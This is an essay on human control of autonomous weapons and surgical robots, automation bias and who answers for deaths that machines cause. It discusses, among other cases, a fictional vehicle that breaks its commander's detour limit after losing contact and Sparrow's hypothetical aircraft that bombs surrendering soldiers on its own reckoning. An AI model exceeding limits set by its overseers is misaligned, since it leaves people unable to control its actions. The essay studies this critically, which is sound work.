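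The British Brimstone missile shows how narrow the limits on L5 have to be. If a pilot fires a group of missiles at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the pilot has clearly chosen the targets. Brimstone could also search a "kill box", an area marked on a map, and hit whatever matched its description of a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the missile chooses the targets in this mode, although they call it a borderline case. An early version worked only this way, which did not fit the rules for British forces in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick out the target with a laser.

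### Surgery on bone and on bowel

Ficuciello and colleagues ask the same questions about what a robot does, where and how. They find that a robot's level on the 0-to-5 scale of surgical autonomy does not determine how closely a surgeon must watch it.

At level 0 the robot only copies and steadies the surgeon's movements, so she keeps control as long as she can see that it does what she intends. At level 1 it may resist her hand to keep an instrument out of a forbidden zone, such as the area around an artery. Because it can now oppose her movements, she must be able to overrule it, and she needs enough time and information to judge when. She has to check the zone more often if software learned where to put it than if she marked it herself and knows why it is there.

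The type of tissue matters most at level 2, where the robot carries out a task while the surgeon watches without touching the controls. ROBODOC milled rigid bone, while STAR, an experimental robot, stitched together the ends of a pig's intestine, which keeps moving. Ficuciello and colleagues put both robots at level 2, but a surgeon supervising STAR has to check the robot more often and judge whether it is adapting properly to each movement.

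At level 3 the robot proposes a plan and the surgeon approves it. Her approval is only a formality unless she can understand why the robot chose that plan and compare it with the alternatives in the time available. This could become harder if robots learn from the results of other robots' operations, since their plans might then be unlike any a surgeon would have thought of.

Ficuciello and colleagues also note that very few microsurgeons can join tiny blood vessels, so a robot that did it could help many more patients by working with less experienced surgeons. But they warn that those surgeons may not recognise when the robot is going wrong. Training might teach them to spot a failing stitch, yet a surgeon who cannot do the procedure cannot take over when the robot stops.

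### An operation and an attack compared

The same steps apply to a hospital that wants to use a robot like STAR on patients and to an army that wants to send a munition like the Israeli Harpy to look for enemy radars near a town. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours and attack without further instructions.

| Step | Robot that stitches bowel | Munition that hunts radars |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Join two ends of bowel for the patient's benefit | Destroy radars, some of which have crews |
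| Where does it work? | In soft tissue that keeps moving | In an area where civilians come and go and radars move |
| How does it work? | Plans stitches from camera images and adjusts them | Searches for hours and recognises radar signals |
| Which reasons must it track? | Make a sound join, spare other tissue, stop if the patient is in danger | Hit only military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians |
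| Who must understand it? | A surgeon who knows its limits and answers for the operation | A commander who knows what it cannot detect and answers for the attack |
| What control follows? | Close supervision, with the power to stop it and take over | A person chooses each target after checking its surroundings |

The surgical robot needs less human control than the radar-seeking munition, even though bowel is difficult to operate on. The surgeon sees the tissue the robot is stitching and can usually stop it between stitches without harming the patient. The munition detects only the radar, not a school beside it, so it cannot take into account the most important reason not to attack. This remains true even if its commander understands the weakness. Someone with a camera image of the site could see whether a school is there.

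A weapon that can circle for nine hours often has time to wait for a person to approve the strike, so speed is a weak reason for leaving that person out. Jamming is a stronger reason because it can cut the connection, and a radar crew may also switch off its transmitter before the person answers. If the army cannot keep a connection, it can use the munition only where no civilians are likely to be, or for a few minutes over a place it has just watched. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want states to agree on that exception first.

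### Automation bias and approval in name only

All these schemes assume that a person who can correct a machine will do so. Bainbridge (1983) observed that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the ordinary work and leave the operator to deal with whatever goes wrong. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* describes how people become complacent or rely too much on a system that is usually right. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, someone who checks 100 a day will come across a mistake about once every ten days, and has to be alert when it comes.

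Automation bias affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so the drop overstates how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy compared with reading alone. The study also differed from practice in that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Even so, a hospital could not count on such readers to catch most of the machine's errors.

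Human control showed the same weakness in war when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but its training gave it little reason to do so.

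Approval can also be too quick to involve any judgment. In 2024 the magazine *+972* published an investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. It relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, even though officers believed the software was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officer's account is accurate, he was in the loop in the same sense as the soldier with the button, because checking that a target is male doesn't show whether he is a fighter.

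Human approval can be meaningful even at a high pace. If US forces attacked 1,000 targets a day in Iran, as Rickli told AFP, and each check took half an hour, about 63 people working eight-hour shifts could have done the checking. Judging whether approval is meaningful requires knowing how long each reviewer has, what the reviewer can see and how often reviewers say no. An army or hospital could also test its reviewers by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans.

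A human veto may give less control than a requirement for human approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that automation bias gets worse when the human can only override decisions a machine has already made. As weapons get faster, the supervisor also has less time to object. Cummings (2006) warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the interface may also act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause.

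Human supervisors cannot prevent some failures. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that technical design choices often cause these failures, and warns against making the human a scapegoat. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver has neither the time nor the information to take over, and so was never really in control.

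Scoring human control of a weapon can show where that control is weak. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates how well a state understands a weapon, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. For override, a weapon scores 0 if nobody can abort its attack, 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may fail, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. The paper combines the five ratings into a weighted score, but reports that no published evidence was found on how to set the weights. With equal weights, a weapon that nobody can stop would still score 0.8 if it scored 1 on the other four ratings, so requiring a minimum for each rating would be safer.

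### When waiting for a human may kill the patient

Some emergencies leave too little time for human approval. Ficuciello and colleagues consider severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. A robot might one day reach the artery and stop the bleeding faster than a surgeon could assess its plan. They suggest the robot could start by default while the surgeon has a brief chance to veto it. In the most urgent cases, it might act with no human check. They call this "restricted unconditional autonomy" and would limit it to small parts of an operation, such as stabilising the patient.

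Whether immediate treatment saves more lives than waiting for the surgeon depends on how often the robot's alarms are false. Suppose immediate treatment saves 80 of every 100 patients who are really bleeding, and waiting saves 60. Suppose also that needless treatment kills five of every 100 patients who are not bleeding, and that the surgeon would recognise every false alarm. If a share *q* of alarms is false, then per 100 alarms, immediate treatment saves 20(1 − *q*) more bleeding patients than waiting but kills 5*q* patients who were not bleeding. The robot should therefore act immediately if fewer than 80% of its alarms are false. If needless treatment killed 40 in 100, it should do so only if fewer than a third were false.

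Ficuciello and colleagues present this as a case for giving up meaningful human control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, that may be unnecessary. The emergency rules out approval at the moment of action, but surgeons could decide beforehand which signs justify immediate action, test how reliably the robot recognises them, and take responsibility for the rule. The patient could agree to it before the operation, provided someone explains that the surgeon may be unable to stop the robot. An implanted defibrillator already works much like this.

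Armies face emergencies too, and a ship's crew may die if its gun has to wait for permission to shoot down a missile. But in surgery, the patient who might die from a delay is also the one who might die from a false alarm. When a weapon attacks a vehicle because the side using it is in a hurry, the speed usually benefits different people from those a mistake would harm. This is a reason to accept faster decisions from a gun that stops missiles than from a weapon that attacks people.

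### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (April 2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues proposed dropping the requirement that humans control military machines. They argue that a machine that needs constant supervision loses its speed advantage, and that an enemy can disable it by jamming the connection. Their model is mission command, which Western armies inherited from Prussia. A commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a related idea, weapon instructions modelled on the directives that patients write about their future care.

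Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional story. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander puts him in an unmanned vehicle, which offers three routes. She picks a partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour adds more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify her with a recommendation.

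The vehicle is raising dust, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% and is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when it is already partway along. The soldier reaches the hospital. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, the quality that commanders want in a human subordinate.

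For an evacuation, the vehicle's choice seems right. The commander wanted the soldier to live, the limit served that aim, and stopping beside a tree would have defeated it. But the story also shows how command can weaken the requirement. The limit no longer constrained the vehicle once nobody could answer, and the approval came too late to affect the decision to leave the route. A weapon that treated the edge of its permitted area the same way could lose its connection, find a tank 500 metres outside, and attack because its mission was to destroy tanks. The commander might have drawn the line there because of a refugee camp missing from the weapon's data.

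Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised a Dutch proposal to let commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They argue that limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate are rarely enough, because civilians can arrive and targets can move after launch. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a more general trade-off, in which people who decide in advance have more time to think about moral questions but know less about the situation the machine will meet than people who decide on the spot, who may have only seconds. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping the ability to adjust them later, but people cannot make those adjustments if they lose the connection to the machine.

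Part of the dispute is over what "control" means. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, so a vehicle that is out of contact is not under such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a live connection, so limits set in advance could count as control if the machine reliably responded to the reasons behind them. That condition is hard to meet. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot share a commander's understanding as a person does, and rely instead on a working model of her intentions. Their story assumes that such a model works in combat, and an army would have to prove this before using one.

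They also argue that a chain of human responsibility always leads to the decision to deploy a machine. That chain may identify who is answerable, but it does not help the people in the refugee camp. Commanders who give machines this much freedom should at least specify which limits a machine may relax when it loses contact and which it may never relax. For example, an ambulance may be allowed to arrive late, but a weapon that cannot reach its commander should not be allowed to attack outside its area, even if that means missing the tank.

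## Who answers for a death that a machine's decision caused?

Limits and supervision cannot prevent every wrongful death. When a machine wrongly kills someone, the family may want an explanation, compensation, the fault corrected, and whoever was to blame punished. A company can pay and correct the fault even if nobody there did anything wrong. But punishment requires a guilty person, and with some machines it is hard to find one.

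### Machines that learn after they are sold

Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With ordinary products, the manufacturer hands control to the user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

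This division is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child. The programmer never told it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Better programming would not rule out such accidents, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Engineers also can't search a neural network for a bad rule and delete it, as they could with older software. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he concludes that society must find some way to deal with the responsibility gap, both legally and morally.

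Matthias's argument is weaker for software that developers freeze before release, since they can test the version they sell. Even a machine that keeps learning may go wrong at a known rate. Matthias dismisses such rates because they do not guarantee that any particular action will be free of error. But people often answer for risks they can only estimate. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend cannot know whether a car is coming, but is still to blame for a crash if there is one.

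### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The same attack by a human pilot would be a war crime, but it is unclear who should stand trial when a machine decides to carry it out.

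When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. They also built it to learn and make its own choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose these victims, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

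Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, because enemies deserve at least that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that any war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that would typically leave nobody to blame. The army could punish the commander anyway, but that would wrong the commander instead of the victims.

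Sparrow's argument applies only to future machines that form and revise their own beliefs and goals. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to artillery, where the officer who orders the shot answers for shells that land in the wrong place.

### Blaming the person who deploys the machine

Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller think this comparison counts against his argument. A warlord who arms children and sends them to fight is clearly responsible for the people they kill, while parents who had no reason to expect their ten-year-old to commit murder are not responsible for the killing. The warlord is to blame because he gave a dangerous task to someone he knew lacked the judgment for it. An officer who launches a weapon that he knows cannot recognise a surrender is to blame for the same reason.

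When victims' families want someone to blame, they can blame an officer for taking the risk of using the weapon. An officer who ignores reports that a weapon has attacked ambulances and uses it again is reckless, even though he does not choose the next ambulance it attacks. But an officer who had good evidence that the weapon was reliable, and used it only where the law allowed, may have done nothing wrong when it failed.

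Several people may share the blame. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. An officer could answer for approving a weapon after poor tests, and a commander for using it outside its limits. But each person's share may be too small for anyone to face serious consequences.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

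*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes that someone of high rank, such as a general or president, should sign a "blank check" before an army deploys autonomous robots. The signatory would accept blame and punishment for whatever the robots did, much as a ship's captain answers for the crew, and would get the credit if they did well. Blaming the signatory would not be unfair, as Sparrow worried, because the signatory had volunteered. If nobody would sign, the army should not use the robots.

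The proposal gives the signatory a strong reason to have the robots tested properly, but it does not make anyone guilty. An innocent man who offers to serve a murderer's prison sentence does not become a murderer, and a general's signature cannot make her guilty of a massacre she neither intended nor could have foreseen. The signature can oblige her to explain what happened, resign, and make sure that the victims' families are paid. A person can therefore accept the duties of an office and responsibility for compensation in advance, but not blame.

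Signatories also need to know what they are accepting. Devitt proposes written directives for weapons that would record a commander's decisions beforehand. Devitt also wants commanders to work with a weapon in trials and simulations first. If the weapon acts too fast for people to follow, the simulation should slow it down. A commander who saw the weapon attack civilians in a simulation and used it anyway would deserve blame because of what she knew, not because she signed.

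### Paying and correcting without blame

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a death that a machine's decision caused. Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a required level of reliability. The engineer or the inspector is probably at fault if a bridge collapses under a load it should have carried. But perhaps nobody is at fault if it collapses in rain expected once in 300 years, because building it to withstand such rain would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere. Compensation may be owed even when nobody did wrong. A drug company, for example, may be right to sell a useful drug and still owe compensation to the few people the drug harms.

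They apply the same reasoning to a weapon that mistakenly attacks, for example, one civilian for every 100 combatants. Some of those deaths could be nobody's fault if the weapon put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and was as reliable as current technology allowed. Governments would have a duty to set and enforce the standard, and officials who set it too low would be to blame for the results.

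Under this reply, institutions can pay for harm and prevent it from happening again, but they cannot satisfy a family that rightly wants someone punished. The reply suits a robotaxi accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself noted that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. In 2023, he told The Irish Times that closing the gap now means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

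People may look for someone to punish even when nobody deserves it. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher John Danaher fears that they will make scapegoats of programmers or manufacturers. The article suggests that future robots could be suitable targets if they had "machine guilt", a state that makes a robot revise its behaviour when people criticise it. However, correcting a machine that feels nothing is closer to repair than to punishment. The article also cites an experiment in which a robot wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. 65% of them held the robot at least partly accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine. This suggests that people would be willing to blame robots, but not that robots would deserve it.

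### Did anyone violate the victim's right?

Eggert raises a more basic puzzle about these deaths. Normally, someone violates a person's right not to be killed by breaching a duty not to kill. A machine has no duties, so if a driverless car kills a pedestrian and its designers and owner breached no duty either, it seems that nobody violated the pedestrian's right. Eggert considers three answers and finds problems with each.

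Eggert first considers treating the death as bad luck, like being struck by lightning. But people put the car on the road to earn fares, knowing that such cars would occasionally kill someone. She also objects that this answer gives too little weight to the right not to be harmed, which should at least give the victim a claim to compensation.

Another answer draws on the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. This would give the pedestrian's family a stronger claim than the family of someone killed by lightning. Critics reply that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate anyone's rights, because neither can have duties. Eggert suspects that applying Thomson's view to machines would require a new category for them, as things that could breach duties but not meaningfully fulfil them.

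Engineers could also program the machine to act as though it had duties. Eggert compares such a machine to a person in a closed room who looks up moral decisions in a rulebook and gives them out. The decisions might all be correct, but the machine would still lack the moral receptiveness that she considers essential to moral agency. A car that followed such a rulebook might kill fewer people, but if it did kill someone, it would still be unclear who should answer for the death.

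Another answer relies on the distinction between infringing a right and violating it. The people who put a car on the road may be justified in imposing a small risk on pedestrians. If the car then kills one, they have arguably infringed that person's right without violating it, so they owe compensation even though they did nothing wrong. The duty is theirs throughout, and the car does not need to have any duty of its own. Some philosophers will object that people who take reasonable precautions don't infringe anyone's right just by being unlucky, and this objection is stronger when the machine does something nobody could have foreseen.

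### Fewer deaths or someone to answer for them

Eggert believes that being able to put wrongs right is valuable in itself, so if two systems cause equal harm, we should prefer the one that leaves someone to answer for it. The choice is harder if the system with nobody to blame is also the safer one. If driverless cars halved road deaths but left nobody to blame for the rest, keeping human drivers would mean many more deaths just so that someone could be blamed. Eggert does not settle how much accountability should count, but she thinks preventing violations of rights matters more than putting them right, and she finds it perverse to prefer more harm merely because someone can be held to account for it.

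Giving up blame is a smaller loss if victims still receive compensation. People can owe compensation because they caused a harm or profited from the activity behind it. For driverless cars, such payments look affordable. If Waymo had paid $10 million for each of the two fatal crashes in its 271.3 million miles, regardless of fault, it would have spent about seven cents a mile. A good reason to pay is that driverless cars kill some pedestrians whom human drivers would not have killed, while saving a larger number of other people.

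In war, accepting that no one can be blamed for a death could itself lead to more deaths. Sparrow points out that states could not prosecute war crimes if they could not identify who was responsible, and the threat of prosecution helps restrain armies. So a promise of fewer deaths is a weaker reason to accept a responsibility gap for weapons than for cars.

### How much did the human contribute?

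Armies often answer these worries by requiring a human to approve each attack. The human is then easy to identify, but may have had little influence on the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring that influence using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose result is certain has zero.

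Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the action that follows. The human's share of responsibility is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. If the recommendation tells us exactly what will happen, the human's share is zero.

Suppose a weapon's software recommends attacking half of the objects it detects and sparing the other half. An operator makes the final decision about each object and overrules the software once in every 1,000 recommendations of either kind. He still attacks half of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999, or about 0.011 bits. His share is therefore 1.1%, although no attack happens without him. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

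| What the operator does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0% |
| Goes against it once in 1,000 decisions | 1.1% |
| Goes against it once in 100 decisions | 8.1% |
| Goes against it once in 10 decisions | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure, which depends on the operator's independence rather than the quality of his judgment. An operator who checks every recommendation carefully and finds them all correct gets the same score as one who approves them without looking.

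Douer and Meyer also modelled an operator who uses the software perfectly rationally. The human share fell below 20% when the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. Requiring approval gave the same share as allowing a veto, because the model ignores time pressure and the operator has the same information in both cases. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. They also warn about "moral crumple zones", other researchers' term for people who take the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

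The score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine guilt in a particular case. An operator with a share of 1% is still to blame if he sees children on the screen and approves the strike. But a low share gives investigators a reason to also investigate the people who designed his job.

### What the law does now

| | Faulty medical device | Driverless car | Unlawful strike |
|---|---|---|---|
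| Who usually pays | The manufacturer, or the hospital if its staff were careless | The manufacturer, operator or owner, often through an insurer | The state, if anyone |
| What the victim must show | In the EU, that a defect caused the harm | In Germany, only that the car's operation caused the harm | A violation of the laws of war, often with no court to hear the claim |
| Whom courts can punish | Companies and people who hide or ignore a danger | Reckless or negligent people, and sometimes companies | People who intend an unlawful attack, and commanders who fail to stop subordinates' crimes |

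In the EU, a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either if the patient shows that it is likely. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, like Matthias's robot dog, remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

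A machine's mistake does not necessarily prove that it was defective. *Artificial intelligence in ventricular arrhythmias and sudden cardiac death* (Antoun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that identified about 79% of the patients who would have a sustained ventricular tachycardia in the next two weeks. If its maker disclosed that figure, one missed patient would not by itself show a defect.

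In 2005 a 21-year-old American died when his implanted Guidant defibrillator short-circuited. Guidant had discovered the fault three years earlier and corrected it in new devices, but had not warned doctors. The company later pleaded guilty to withholding safety information from the FDA and paid more than $296 million, but prosecutors charged no individual. There was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because people at the company knew about the danger and could have acted. American patients can find it harder to get compensation than European patients, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full FDA approval of a device blocks many claims under state law.

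*Driverless cars.* German law makes a car's registered keeper liable for deaths the car causes, even if nobody drove badly and the car had no defect, and compulsory insurance covers the cost. In the United States, victims mostly have to prove negligence or a defect under state law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

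The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at her phone. Investigators found that the software detected the victim, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame, but she was also a moral crumple zone for a company that had given her a job people do badly. A robotaxi with nobody inside has no safety driver to take the blame in this way.

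A state whose strike violates the laws of war owes compensation, but victims can rarely enforce this in court. Most war crimes require intent. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians has that intent and is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act, but this rule assumes that the subordinate is a person who can commit a crime. A commander who carelessly trusts an unreliable weapon may therefore not be guilty under either rule.

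No court appears to have tried anyone over an attack by an autonomous weapon. The closest case is probably the *Vincennes*, whose crew misread correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an airliner. Victims' families sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis, but an appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because American law bars such suits over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The Pentagon punished no one for the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, after its investigation found no violation of the law.

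States could narrow this gap without settling whether machines have duties. They could make it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly, and they could compensate civilians without requiring proof of fault.
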